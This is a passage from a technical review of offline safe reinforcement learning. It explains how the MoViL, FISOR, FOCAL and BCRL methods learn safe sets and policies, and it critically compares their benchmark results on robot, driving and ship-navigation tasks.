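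In the earlier example with four states, $K_0=\{F,X\}$. The only action in X leads to D, which is outside $K_0$, so $K_1=\{F\}$. F leads back to itself, so the set stops changing. A state that reaches D only after 22 steps leaves the set in round 22. That state was in the budgeted set $S(1)$ because of discounting, which this procedure doesn't use.

With finitely many states, each round either removes a state or changes nothing, so the procedure must stop. If transitions are deterministic, the final set is the zero-violation set for two reasons:

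1. The procedure never removes a state that can stay safe for ever. Such a state has an action leading to another state that can stay safe for ever, and that state is still in the set too.
2. Every state in the final set has an action that leads back into the set. An agent that keeps taking such actions never leaves the set and never commits a violation.

With infinitely many states, the sets can keep shrinking forever, and the natural limit is the set of states that remain after every round. Bertsekas (1972) showed in *Infinite Time Reachability* that this limit can include states from which the agent cannot stay safe forever. Suppose that a state offers infinitely many actions, numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., and that action $n$ leads to $n$ safe steps followed by a violation. For any $k$, some action keeps the agent safe for $k$ steps, so the state remains after every round, but every action eventually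 leads to a violation. In one of Bertsekas's examples, infinitely many states remain after every round, although the agent cannot stay safe forever from any state.

Wang and Zhang rule this out with three conditions. $K_0$ must be closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. The set of possible actions must be closed and bounded, like the range of a steering wheel. Small changes in the state or action must cause only small changes in the distribution of next states. Under these conditions, the sets of actions that lead from a surviving state into $K_0, K_1, K_2,\ldots$ are closed, bounded and nonempty, and each contains the next. At least one action therefore belongs to all of them. That action leads to another surviving state, so the agent can stay safe for ever. Actuators usually meet the condition on actions, but collisions and other impacts can violate the continuity condition.

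### Why the procedure starts from the largest set

A yes-or-no label also has a Bellman equation, but the equation has several solutions. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, write it as

$$b(s,a)=\max\Big\{i(s),\;\min_{a'}b(s',a')\Big\},$$

where $i(s)$ is 1 in a state with a violation and $b$ is 1 for an unsafe action. Labelling everything unsafe always solves this equation. In state F, for example, the equation reduces to $b(F)=b(F)$, which is true for both 0 and 1. For deterministic environments, Castellano and colleagues prove that every other solution describes a set in which the agent can stay safe for ever, and which it cannot enter from outside.

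Castellano and colleagues also train a classifier, but their agent learns online. To stop the classifier from labelling everything unsafe, they give it some points known to be safe, such as states where a pendulum is almost upright. MoViL starts with every violation-free state labelled safe and removes only states that fail the test, so with exact arithmetic it reaches the largest solution.

The oldest practical versions of the procedure need equations of motion. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) describes Saint-Pierre's algorithm, which runs the procedure on a grid of states. To allow for the gaps between grid points, the algorithm counts every grid point near the calculated next state as reachable. The result usually includes some unsafe states, but their share falls as the grid becomes finer. Deffuant and colleagues later trained a classifier on the grid points to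 represent the boundary of each set. MoViL keeps the classifier but replaces the grid and the equations with recorded transitions.

### One round with recorded data

Each round of MoViL is a layer with its own network. For a recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$, let $z=1$ if the transition involved a cost or a physical failure, and let $b_{k-1}(s')=1$ if $s'$ belonged to the learned set of the previous layer. The label for $s$ is

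$$Y_k=(1-z)\,b_{k-1}(s').$$

The label is 1 if the recorded action avoided a violation and led back into the set. Reaching an episode's time limit does not count as a failure.

The same state can have both labels, because different operators took different actions there. Let $p$ be the probability that a given state's label is 1. In a deterministic environment, $p$ is the share of the behaviour policy's actions that lead back into the set. If $p$ is above zero, at least one of those actions is safe, even if it is rare.

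The network's output $H$ minimises a cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, with expectile weights:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\tau\,Y_k\ln H(s)+(1-\tau)(1-Y_k)\ln(1-H(s))\big].$$

For a state with probability $p$, the derivative is zero when $\tau p/H=(1-\tau)(1-p)/(1-H)$, so the best output is

$$H=\frac{\tau p}{\tau p+(1-\tau)(1-p)}.$$

Expectile regression on labels of 0 and 1 would give the same value. Here $\tau$ is above 0.5 because a high output means safe. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the output approaches 1 whenever $p$ is positive:

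| Share of safe actions, $p$ | $\tau=0.5$ | $\tau=0.9$ | $\tau=0.995$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.995 |

Wang and Zhang then undo the effect of $\tau$. In terms of odds, the formula is

$$\frac{H}{1-H}=\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\tau=0.995$, the network's odds are 199 times the true odds, so dividing them by 199 recovers $p$. A further correction, fitted on recordings not used to train the network, shifts all of a layer's estimates up or down together. It can correct a general tendency to over- or underestimate, but not errors that differ between states.

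A state stays in the set if the calibrated estimate $\hat p$ is at least $p_{\min}$, which Wang and Zhang set to 0.1. With perfect fitting, $\tau$ therefore has no effect on the learned set. It only gives the positive labels more weight during training, which probably helps where safe actions are rare. The test now requires at least a tenth of the recorded actions at a state to be safe, rather than just one. MoViL thus depends on how often operators chose safe actions, as cost expectiles do, but the user sets the required share directly.

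The threshold also prevents the bias from growing over successive decisions. The earlier example had a safe and an unsafe action at every decision, a safe share of 20% and $\tau=0.1$, and its cost expectile exceeded a budget of 5 with two decisions left. MoViL would keep the state for any number of decisions, because 20% is above the threshold at every layer and each surviving state passes on a full label of 1. But a safe share of 5% would fail in the first layer.

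Wang and Zhang tried several values of $p_{\min}$ on benchmark tasks. On the DroneCircle task, raising $p_{\min}$ from 0.005 to 0.2 greatly reduced the final policy's cost but also reduced its reward. At 0.3, the reward fell further and the cost rose again.

### Wrong exclusions are permanent

The learned sets can only shrink, so MoViL cannot restore a safe state that it removes by mistake. The removal also changes the labels of transitions into that state from 1 to 0, which can cause MoViL to remove the preceding states in the next layer. By contrast, MoViL tests a wrongly included state again in every later layer.

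If each layer wrongly removed a random 1% of the remaining safe states, 18% of the safe states would be gone after 20 layers. If each layer instead missed 1% of the states it should remove, the next layer would remove most of those. Real errors are less random, since a network tends to misclassify the same states repeatedly, but wrong removals still do more harm than missed ones.

MoViL therefore protects states from which the data contain a long enough safe stretch. If at least $k$ violation-free transitions follow a recorded state, that state stays in the set at layer $k$ whatever the network's output. Let $W_k$ be the set of these protected states. The full update is

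$$\hat K_k=\big(\hat K_{k-1}\cap\{s:\hat p_k(s)\ge p_{\min}\}\big)\cup W_k.$$

In a deterministic environment, this protection is always correct, because the recording proves that the state allows $k$ safe steps. But it covers less of the data as $k$ grows. In a violation-free recording of 64 steps, the last 19 states have fewer than 20 recorded steps ahead of them, so they have no protection at layer 20. The protection also applies only to recorded states, not to others that the network has to classify.

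When Wang and Zhang removed the protection, the policies' average cost rose and their reward fell across eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. The higher cost is surprising, since losing safe states should make an agent more cautious. The cost may have risen because the agent rejects good actions and relies too often on its backup rule. Removing the calibration also raised the cost, but had little effect on reward.

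Training stops when the share of validation states that pass every layer has almost stopped changing. In the car test described below, this meant a change of at most 0.5 percentage points over a window of eight layers, in several consecutive checks. If each layer removes only a few states from a long, narrow dead end, this rule can stop training too early and leave unsafe states in the set.

### What the recovery theorem guarantees

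Wang and Zhang prove that MoViL recovers safe states with enough support in the data. Let $C$ be a set of violation-free states. Suppose that:

- transitions are deterministic, and the conditions for the exact procedure hold;
- from every state in $C$, the behaviour policy has a probability of at least $\alpha$ of taking an action that leads back into $C$ without a violation;
- at every layer, $\hat p$ is at most $\varepsilon_+$ above and at most $\varepsilon_-$ below the true probability of a positive label, for every state still in the learned set;
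- the threshold satisfies $\varepsilon_+<p_{\min}\le\alpha-\varepsilon_-$.

Then $C\subseteq\hat K_k\subseteq K_k$ at every layer, so the final limit contains all of $C$ and no unsafe state.

The proof is by induction. If the learned set contains $C$ at one layer, each state in $C$ has a positive-label probability of at least $\alpha$ at the next. The estimate of this probability is at least $\alpha-\varepsilon_-$, so the state passes the threshold. A state outside $K_k$ has no action that leads into the previous set and no recorded safe stretch of length $k$. Its positive-label probability is therefore 0, and the estimate is at most $\varepsilon_+$, so the state does not pass the threshold.

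For example, when $p_{\min}=0.1$, the theorem always requires estimates to be less than 0.1 too high, and when $\alpha=0.15$, it allows them to be up to 0.05 too low.

The data can support some of these conditions but cannot prove them. Similar state-action pairs with very different outcomes would be evidence against deterministic transitions, but continuous data rarely contain close repeats, so finding no such pairs is only weak evidence that transitions are deterministic. Estimating $\alpha$ requires a candidate for $C$, and most states appear only once, so a network has to estimate the share of safe actions at a given state. Held-out recordings show the average error of $\hat p$, but the theorem requires a bound at every state. The conditions on the action set and on $K_0$ come from knowledge of the system.

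The error bound also fails at a sharp boundary. Suppose the true probability drops from at least $\alpha$ to 0 between neighbouring states. A network with a continuous output gives both states nearly the same estimate, so $\varepsilon_+$ and $\varepsilon_-$ must add up to at least $\alpha$, but the theorem requires their sum to be smaller than $\alpha$. The guarantee is therefore realistic only for a set $C$ that lies some distance from the states MoViL has to remove.

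### The test with a simulated car

Wang and Zhang tested the learned set on the simulated car described earlier, which must steer around a circular obstacle. The state includes only the car's position and heading, so they could use a numerical solution on a grid of about 331,000 points as a reference. The 200,000 recorded transitions began either at random positions or near the obstacle, and the steering was either random or at one of its two limits.

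The three methods then classified 60,000 test states. Half of the positions were spread evenly over the area, and half were in a ring around the obstacle. The overlap is the number of states in both the learned set and the reference set, divided by the number in at least one of them. The results are averages over three random seeds.

| Method | Overlap | False safe | False unsafe | Training time |
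|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 seconds |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 seconds |
| El-Hajj and colleagues, with known equations of motion | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 50 minutes |

MoViL and the method of El-Hajj and colleagues came about equally close to the reference. Their overlap with it differed by 0.27 points, which is about as large as MoViL's standard deviation across seeds (0.25), so the difference is not evidence that MoViL is more accurate.

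Overlap also gives little weight to the more dangerous error, which is classifying an unsafe state as safe. The published rates imply that only about one test state was unsafe for every ten that were safe, so a method that called every state safe would have an overlap of roughly 90%. FISOR did best on the false safe rate, admitting no unsafe state in any of the three runs.

Wang and Zhang attribute FISOR's caution to its inexact zero threshold, but as explained earlier, discounting would make the set too large. They did not test other causes, so the explanations below are inferences.

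The most likely cause is that FISOR requires a larger share of a state's actions to be safe than MoViL does. In the earlier example with two actions, FISOR required about 73% with the benchmark settings of Zheng and colleagues, whereas MoViL needs only 10%. In some states near the obstacle, the only safe action is a full turn to one side. If half of the recorded actions were at the steering limits, split equally between left and right, about 25% of the actions in such a state would be safe, so MoViL would keep the state and FISOR would remove it. This explanation assumes that Wang and Zhang used the benchmark's values for $h$ in FISOR, but they do not specify their values.

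The gap may therefore come largely from the settings. If FISOR also used a $\tau$ of 0.995 instead of 0.9, its required share in the same example would fall to about 11%, close to MoViL's. Wang and Zhang do not report testing FISOR with other settings.

The recorded actions may also have favoured MoViL. If all steering had been random, with no extra samples at the limits, less than 10% of the actions in states that require nearly a full turn would have been safe, and MoViL would have removed those states too.

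The test covers only short horizons, so MoViL's average overlap exceeded 99% by layer 8 and levelled off around layer 10, and training stopped after 20 to 23 layers. MoViL's labels should have the greatest advantage over discounted values in states hundreds of steps from a violation, but the test contains no such states.

### Random transitions and positive budgets

The recovery theorem assumes deterministic transitions, although the exact procedure also allows random ones. When transitions are random, the label probability depends on both the operators' choices and the transitions, so $p=0.1$ can mean that a tenth of the recorded actions are safe or that the only available action avoids a violation one time in ten. MoViL keeps the state in both cases, even though in the second the best policy still has a 90% chance of a violation.

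Repeating the test does not solve this. Suppose each step in some state has a 50% chance of causing a crash and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The label probability is 0.5 at every layer, so the state never leaves the set, although the chance of surviving ten steps is about 0.1%. Protected stretches are also unreliable here, because a recording may be safe only by luck. MoViL trains another network to estimate each action's chance of success, but that network's labels depend on the same learned sets.

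MoViL is also limited to a budget of zero. A transition with any positive cost counts as a violation, so the labels cannot represent that a ship may still incur a cost of 2. Like the violation value in the four-state example, they also do not distinguish a single violation from an endless series of them.

In a deterministic environment, the same procedure could in principle handle budgets by classifying pairs $(s,\delta)$ of a state and a remaining budget, with a negative budget counted as a violation. Under the direct update, the total discounted cost stays within the starting budget exactly when the remaining budget never becomes negative, so the procedure would keep the pairs with $V_C^*(s)\le\delta$. Wang and Zhang do not attempt this extension, which would require sampling budgets during training, as in BCRL.

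## From a safe set to a policy, with benchmark results

A safe set rules out some actions, but it does not rank the remaining ones or specify what to do in states outside the set. BCRL solves the ranking problem by giving the policy its remaining budget as an input. FISOR, FOCAL and MoViL are all designed for zero violations. FISOR uses its learned set to weight recorded actions, FOCAL uses its set to choose the training signal for each transition, and MoViL uses its set to check an action just before the agent takes it.

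### Weighted imitation in FISOR

Zheng and colleagues divide the task as Yu and colleagues do, with reward inside the set and safety outside it. They replace the values of the current policy with advantages learned beforehand. The reward advantage $A_r(s,a)=Q_r(s,a)-V_r(s)$ measures how much better an action is than the state's value, and $A_h(s,a)=Q_h(s,a)-V_h(s)$ does the same for violations. FISOR's objective at each state is

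$$\begin{cases}\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[A_r(s,a)]\ \text{ using only actions with }Q_h(s,a)\le0, & V_h(s)\le0,\\[2pt] \min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[A_h(s,a)], & V_h(s)>0,\end{cases}$$

with a cap on the divergence of $\pi$ from the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$ in both cases. Neither advantage depends on the policy in training, so this removes the circular dependence that makes Lagrangian methods oscillate.

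Treating the cap as a price on divergence turns each case into maximising $\mathbb{E}_\pi[A]-\tfrac1\alpha D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$, where $A$ is $A_r$ or $-A_h$. The solution is proportional to $\pi_\beta e^{\alpha A}$, so the policy is a reweighted version of the recorded behaviour:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,w(s,a),\qquad w(s,a)=\begin{cases}e^{\alpha_1A_r(s,a)}\,\mathbf{1}_{Q_h(s,a)\le0}, & V_h(s)\le0,\\ e^{-\alpha_2A_h(s,a)}, & V_h(s)>0.\end{cases}$$

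Larger values of $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ let the policy move further from the data. Suppose crews in one state inside the set crossed a lane, took a detour or waited, each a third of the time, and the reward advantages of these actions are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4. Crossing is unsafe, so its weight is 0 and the new policy never crosses. With $\alpha_1=3$, the detour has weight 1.82 and waiting has weight 0.30, so the new policy takes the detour 86% of the time.

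FISOR represents this policy with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise. In training, the network receives a recorded action mixed with random noise and predicts the noise, and its squared error is multiplied by $w(s,a)$. To choose an action, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. Weighting the error has the same effect as drawing the training actions from the reweighted distribution, so Zheng and colleagues can prove that the ideal network samples from exactly $\pi$. A simpler Gaussian policy has a single peak, so if the data contain safe passages on both sides of an obstacle, it may steer between them, into the obstacle.

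To act, FISOR generates 16 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest $Q_h$. This adds a safety margin but gives up some reward inside the set, where every action with $Q_h\le0$ should already be safe.

When FISOR wrongly treats a safe state as unsafe, the error mostly reduces reward. Suppose $V_h$ is positive at a state because safe actions are rare in the data, although one exists. Reward then has no effect on the policy's training at that state, but the weight $e^{-\alpha_2A_h}$ is still much larger for the safe action. If $Q_h$ is −1 for that action and about 25 for the others, even $\alpha_2=0.1$ makes its weight 13 times as large.

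### Recovery outside the set

Agents can leave the set because of estimation errors or random events, and some start outside it. Zheng and colleagues measured how much FISOR's behaviour outside the set matters by setting all weights there to zero, so the policy had no training examples for those states. They also tried a Gaussian policy in place of the diffusion model. The table gives normalised costs at a limit of 10.

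| Task | Full FISOR | No training outside the set | Gaussian policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.26 | 4.61 | 0.72 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.83 | 4.00 | 2.71 |
| CarPush1 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.21 |
| CarButton2 | 0.58 | 6.53 | 1.73 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.33 | 5.46 | 2.82 |
| CarPush2 | 0.89 | 3.10 | 4.45 |

Without training outside the set, agents exceeded the cost limit in five of the six tasks, and the cost in CarButton1 rose from about 3 to 46 per episode. The agents must therefore have spent a lot of time in states that FISOR classifies as unsafe. But the experiment does not separate the benefit of minimising violations from that of having any training data for those states. A comparison with ordinary imitation outside the set would have been more informative.

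FISOR's recovery rule also doesn't favor actions that would end a violation already happening, though it can help an agent avoid or delay one. During a violation, $h(s)=M$, the largest possible value, so the training target for $Q_h$ equals $M$ whatever the agent does. With exact values, every action then has $A_h=0$ and a weight of 1, so the policy imitates the data. An accumulated cost value, which Ganai and colleagues recommend outside the set, distinguishes a short violation from a long one.

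### One critic for each transition in FOCAL

Keswani and colleagues call their method FOCAL (feasibility-optimized conditional actor learning). It learns its safe set in almost the same way as FISOR but replaces the exponential weights with gradients. Its policy is a conditional variational autoencoder. An encoder compresses a recorded action into a short code, and a decoder reconstructs an action $\hat a$ from the state and the code. For a recorded pair $(s,a)$, the loss is

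$$\begin{cases}\|a-\hat a\|^2-\lambda_r\,Q_r(s,\hat a), & V_h(s)\le0\text{ and }Q_h(s,a)\le0,\\ \|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda_h\,Q_h(s,\hat a), & V_h(s)>0\text{ and }Q_h(s,a)>0,\end{cases}$$

plus a term that keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. FOCAL leaves out transitions for which $V_h$ and $Q_h$ have different signs. Each remaining transition pushes the reconstructed action either towards more reward or towards less danger, so there is no price to tune between the two critics. They still interact indirectly, because all transitions train the same network.

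The squared distance keeps the policy near the data. Inside the set, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$\hat a=a+\frac{\lambda_r}{2}\nabla_{\hat a}Q_r(s,\hat a).$$

If the slopes of $Q_r$ and $Q_h$ with respect to the action are at most $L_r$ and $L_h$, the target is at most $\lambda_rL_r/2$ from the recorded action, and its $Q_h$ is at most $\lambda_rL_rL_h/2$. Since this bound is above zero, the target can be unsafe. The risk is greatest near the boundary, where $Q_h$ may rise steeply from −1 towards 25. The bound covers only training targets, and the decoder's actions in use can deviate further.

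Keswani and colleagues' case against exponential weights concerns errors in the advantage. If the estimate is $A+\epsilon$ and the weight is $e^{(A+\epsilon)/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ corresponds to $1/\alpha$ in FISOR, the error multiplies the correct weight by $e^{\epsilon/\tau}$. For a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, this factor has

$$\text{mean }e^{\sigma^2/(2\tau^2)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{variance }e^{\sigma^2/\tau^2}\big(e^{\sigma^2/\tau^2}-1\big).$$

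When $\sigma=\tau$, the mean is 1.65 and the standard deviation is 2.16. When $\sigma=2\tau$, they are 7.4 and 54, so a few transitions with large positive errors can dominate training. For FOCAL, Keswani and colleagues prove a bound on the variance proportional to $\sigma^2$, so doubling $\sigma$ only doubles the bound on the standard deviation.

The comparison makes exponential weights look worse than they are in practice. Most implementations, including FISOR's, cap the weights, which bounds the variance but gives all actions that reach the cap the same weight. The theorem for FOCAL also assumes that the decoder adds random noise to its actions, and the bound grows without limit as this noise shrinks. But the actual loss evaluates the critics at the decoder's output without noise, so training depends on the critics' slopes, which can be wrong even where their values are nearly right.

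The experimental comparison is therefore more useful. Keswani and colleagues trained FOCAL with capped exponential weights instead of gradients on two tasks, AntVelocity and DroneCircle, and left everything else unchanged. The cost varied more during training and rose above the limit several times, whereas it stayed below the limit with gradients.

When FOCAL acts, it draws 16 random codes, decodes them into actions and discards those with $Q_h>0$. It then takes the remaining action with the highest reward value or, if none remains, the action with the lowest $Q_h$. Near the boundary, it draws the codes from a narrower distribution, which makes typical actions more likely. In CarGoal1, this adaptive width gave a normalised cost of 0.80, compared with 1.63, 1.36 and 1.43 for three fixed widths. The adaptive width always lies between the smallest and largest of those three, so the improvement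 must come from varying the width or from chance.

The candidate check misses many dangers. In three tasks, Keswani and colleagues found that the critic had classified the executed action as safe at 12.5% to 25.7% of all steps that preceded a violation in the same episode. Some of these actions may have been safe and followed by a later mistake. Keswani and colleagues accordingly claim no guarantee for individual states. FOCAL's main practical advantage over FISOR is speed, because it needs only one pass through the network. FOCAL took 1.43 seconds to run a thousand steps of the Walker2d velocity task, compared with about 18 for FISOR.

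### Checking proposed actions in MoViL

Wang and Zhang train the policy without using the safe set at all. They keep the recorded episodes with a total cost of at most 10, select the 20% of these with the highest reward, and train a Gaussian policy to imitate them. The set comes in only when the agent acts:

1. The policy proposes its average action.
2. Two networks estimate the probability that this action avoids a violation and leads back into the learned set. If the lower estimate is at least 0.99, the agent takes the action.
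3. Otherwise, MoViL adds nine random variations of the proposed action and takes whichever of the ten has the lowest predicted cost.

The predicted cost assumes that the behaviour policy acts from the next step onward. Because it is a sum, it can favour ending a violation quickly, unlike FISOR's rule. But MoViL does not apply the safety check to the replacement, so it may choose an action that fails the check even though another candidate would pass. All the candidates are also close to the original proposal, so if the policy proposes a left turn and only a hard right turn is safe, the fallback is unlikely to find it.

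The threshold of 0.99 is strict for one step but not for a whole episode in a random environment. If every action had a 1% chance of failure, fewer than one episode in a hundred would get through 500 steps without a failure.

Wang and Zhang compared the full method with two simpler versions on eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. Imitation alone earned the most reward, with an average cost close to the limit. The version that always took the candidate with the lowest predicted cost earned much less reward and still had a higher cost than the full method. So the check improves safety and works better than minimising predicted cost at every step, but much of the full method's performance already comes from selecting good episodes.

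Training the safety networks on only 25% of the data also gave similar results on three tasks to training them on the full dataset. The imitation policy and the cost critic still used all the data, so the experiment doesn't show that MoViL as a whole works with a quarter of it.

### Results on the DSRL benchmark

All four methods kept the average cost within the limit on every task their developers tested. The last three columns of the table give normalised reward and normalised cost.

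| Method | Cost limits | Episodes per task | Tasks within limit | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10 in Safety-Gymnasium, otherwise 5 | 60 | 26 of 26 | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 |
| FOCAL | 10 in Safety-Gymnasium, otherwise 5 | 60 | 26 of 26 | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.70 |
| MoViL | 10 | 60 | 17 of 17 | not tested | 0.56 / 0.04 | 0.58 / 0.03 |
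| BCRL | three benchmark limits, averaged | 180 | 38 of 38 | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 |

Each method was trained with three random seeds and tested for 20 episodes per seed. For BCRL, Brahmanage and Kumar repeated the test at each of the three limits.

Comparisons are most reliable within a single paper. Zheng and colleagues compared FISOR with six other methods, none of which met the limit on all 26 tasks. FISOR had the highest reward of any safe method on 20 tasks, including seven where it was the only safe method. The other methods constrain average cost and usually have looser limits. Zheng and colleagues also varied the limit for such methods in three environments and found that a stricter limit sometimes raised the final cost.

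Keswani and colleagues compared FOCAL with FISOR and other methods under the same limits. The constrained decision transformer (CDT) predicts actions from a target reward and a target cost. LSPC uses an autoencoder to represent safe actions, then searches among them for those with high reward.

| Family | CDT | LSPC | FISOR | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (9 tasks) | 0.61 / 3.65 | 0.49 / 1.29 | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.47 / 0.39 |
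| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | 0.63 / 2.09 | 0.43 / 0.32 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.54 / 0.17 |
| MetaDrive (9 tasks) | 0.25 / 1.45 | 0.59 / 1.22 | 0.36 / 0.25 | 0.35 / 0.70 |

FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR on 14 of the 17 robot tasks. In MetaDrive it earned about the same reward as FISOR at almost three times the cost, so replacing the exponential weights did not help everywhere.

In Wang and Zhang's comparison, GSCO was the only other method that met the limit on all 17 tasks. It restricts how far the policy can move from the data in a learned space of actions. MoViL earned more reward than GSCO on 14 tasks and less on two.

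CAPS came closest to BCRL. It met the limits on 34 of 38 tasks, and its average rewards for the robots, 0.36 and 0.57, were similar to BCRL's. In MetaDrive, BCRL's reward was 0.69 and CAPS's was 0.38. Choosing between BCRL's soft and direct budget updates for each family improved the rewards but did not affect the number of safe tasks, because both versions met the limits on all 38.

Methods without a learned safe set also meet the cost limits on most tasks. BC-Safe, for example, imitates episodes whose total cost is under the limit, and needs separate training for each limit. In the published results that Brahmanage and Kumar list, it was safe on 31 of the 38 tasks. BCRL's average reward was higher than BC-Safe's by 0.04 in Safety-Gymnasium, 0.06 in Bullet-Safety-Gym and 0.51 in MetaDrive.

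Su and colleagues met the cost limit on 35 of 38 tasks with B2R, a sequence model that also discards the episodes over the limit. It then raises the remaining-cost labels in each kept episode so that every episode starts at the limit. With a limit of 10, an episode that cost 7 starts with a label of 10 and ends with 3. The model learns from every safe episode with the same starting label it will receive in use.

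### Why the tables cannot be merged

The cost limits differ too much for the normalised costs to be compared. A policy with an average cost of 8 per episode in a Bullet-Safety-Gym task has a normalised cost of 1.6 under FISOR's limit of 5, 0.8 under MoViL's limit of 10, and 0.47 when averaged over BCRL's limits of 10, 20 and 40. A looser limit also allows behaviour that earns more reward. The tasks differ too, because Keswani and colleagues replaced two of FISOR's tasks with two others.

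Converting the costs to the same units does not solve the problem, because the same method performs differently in different papers. On MetaDrive's easydense task, FISOR has a normalised cost of 0.25 in its own paper and 1.26 in Wang and Zhang's. With limits of 5 and 10, these are average costs of 1.25 and 12.6 per episode, a tenfold difference. LSPC varies even more on AntRun:

| Paper | Reward | Normalised cost |
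|---|---|---|
| Keswani and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Brahmanage and Kumar | 0.66 | 1.43 |
| Wang and Zhang | 0.94 | 1.46 |

Part of the variation may come from how each team selected its policy. According to Brahmanage and Kumar, LSPC's developers tested their policy every 20,000 steps of a million-step training run, which let them select a good one. This requires a simulator, which an offline user often doesn't have. In their main comparison, Brahmanage and Kumar used LSPC's policy from the end of training, and its average cost in MetaDrive was 1.24. When they selected the best policy for each method, both LSPC and BCRL were safe in every environment.

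Selecting the policy with the lowest measured cost from many tests also makes it look safer than it is. If 50 saved policies all had a true normalised cost of 1.2 and testing added a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the lowest measured cost would average about 0.75. Testing the selected policy on new episodes would remove this bias.

At least some of the error bars for older methods in Keswani and colleagues' table also probably don't belong to the averages beside them. On the 24 tasks shared with Zheng and colleagues' paper, the table gives the same averages for FISOR and five older methods. But at least some of the older methods' error bars match results from the DSRL benchmark, which used different limits. For example, the cost of CPQ on CarButton1 is 40.06 ± 5.71 in the FOCAL paper and 9.66 ± 5.71 in the benchmark. These error bars therefore can't be used to judge whether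 FOCAL's advantage is larger than chance.

### What an average below the limit can hide

BCRL's normalised cost on PointButton1 is 0.79 ± 2.10, which counts as safe. Brahmanage and Kumar's table does not define the spread, but its size implies that some results were far above the limit of 1. If every value were at most 1, no square would exceed the original value, so the average square would be at most 0.79. The average square is the squared mean plus the variance, $0.79^2+2.10^2\approx5.0$, so some values must exceed 1.

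The spread can't be over the three seeds, because three non-negative numbers with a mean of 0.79 have a standard deviation of at most 1.37. If it is over the nine combinations of seed and limit, one of them had a mean cost of at least 5.7 times its limit. If it is over single episodes, at least one episode had a cost more than six times its limit, because the largest value is at least the mean of the squares divided by the mean, which is about 6.4. The figures would fit, for example, if one episode in ten had a cost of seven times the limit and the rest had a cost of a tenth of it.

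The same test shows that at least one value was above the limit on at least 19 of BCRL's 38 tasks. BCRL's theorem limits only the expected cost, so this result doesn't contradict it, but the result matters when a single bad episode is unacceptable.

A cost of zero is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A policy with a 5% chance of a violation in each episode would still complete 60 test episodes without one about 5% of the time. Because FISOR, FOCAL and MoViL aim for zero violations, the share of episodes with any violation would be more informative than the average cost.

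### Ships in the Singapore Strait

Brahmanage and Kumar also tested BCRL on ship traffic. Their simulator uses about 125,000 voyages of cargo ships and tankers, recorded over two years with a position every ten seconds. The agent observes its own recent track and those of the ten nearest ships, and chooses how far to move and turn. It receives a reward of 100 for coming within 200 metres of its goal, and a cost of 1 for each step that brings it within 555 metres of another ship.

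The policies were tested in the 20% most congested scenarios, with three seeds and 100 episodes per seed. The other ships replayed their recorded tracks.

| | Steps close to another ship | Voyages that reached the goal | Average speed | Deviation from the captain's track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded captains | 30% | 100% | 4.4 m/s | 0 m |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% | 3.7 m/s | 52 m |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% | 5.7 m/s | 87 m |
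| LSPC | 17% | 23% | 8.5 m/s | 252 m |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% | 21.4 m/s | 371 m |

BCRL had the highest success rate of the learned policies and stayed closest to the captains' tracks. The other methods had fewer close encounters but often failed to reach the goal. CCAC, the constraint-conditioned actor-critic of Guo and colleagues, never reached it, and its average speed of about 42 knots is unrealistic for a tanker.

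The evidence that BCRL is safer than the captains is weak. The difference is four percentage points, and BCRL's rate has a spread of three. The rate is also a share of time steps, so it depends on how long a voyage lasts. Thirty close steps are 30% of a 100-step voyage but 26% of a 115-step one. BCRL's ships were 18% slower than the captains', so longer voyages could explain some of the difference. But a slower ship may also spend more time near others.

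Replaying the other ships makes the simulation less realistic because they do not respond to the agent's ship. A real captain might give way, which would make the encounter safer, or might react to an unexpected manoeuvre in a way that creates a new danger. Brahmanage and Kumar also note that coming within 555 metres does not mean that a collision was imminent.

The actual deviations may be larger than the reported ones, because the published formula takes the square root of the summed squared distances and then divides by the number of steps. By that formula, a ship that stayed 520 metres from the captain's track for 100 steps would have a deviation of 52 metres. If the formula is a misprint and the program computes the average distance correctly, BCRL's ships stayed within about 52 metres of the recorded tracks on average.
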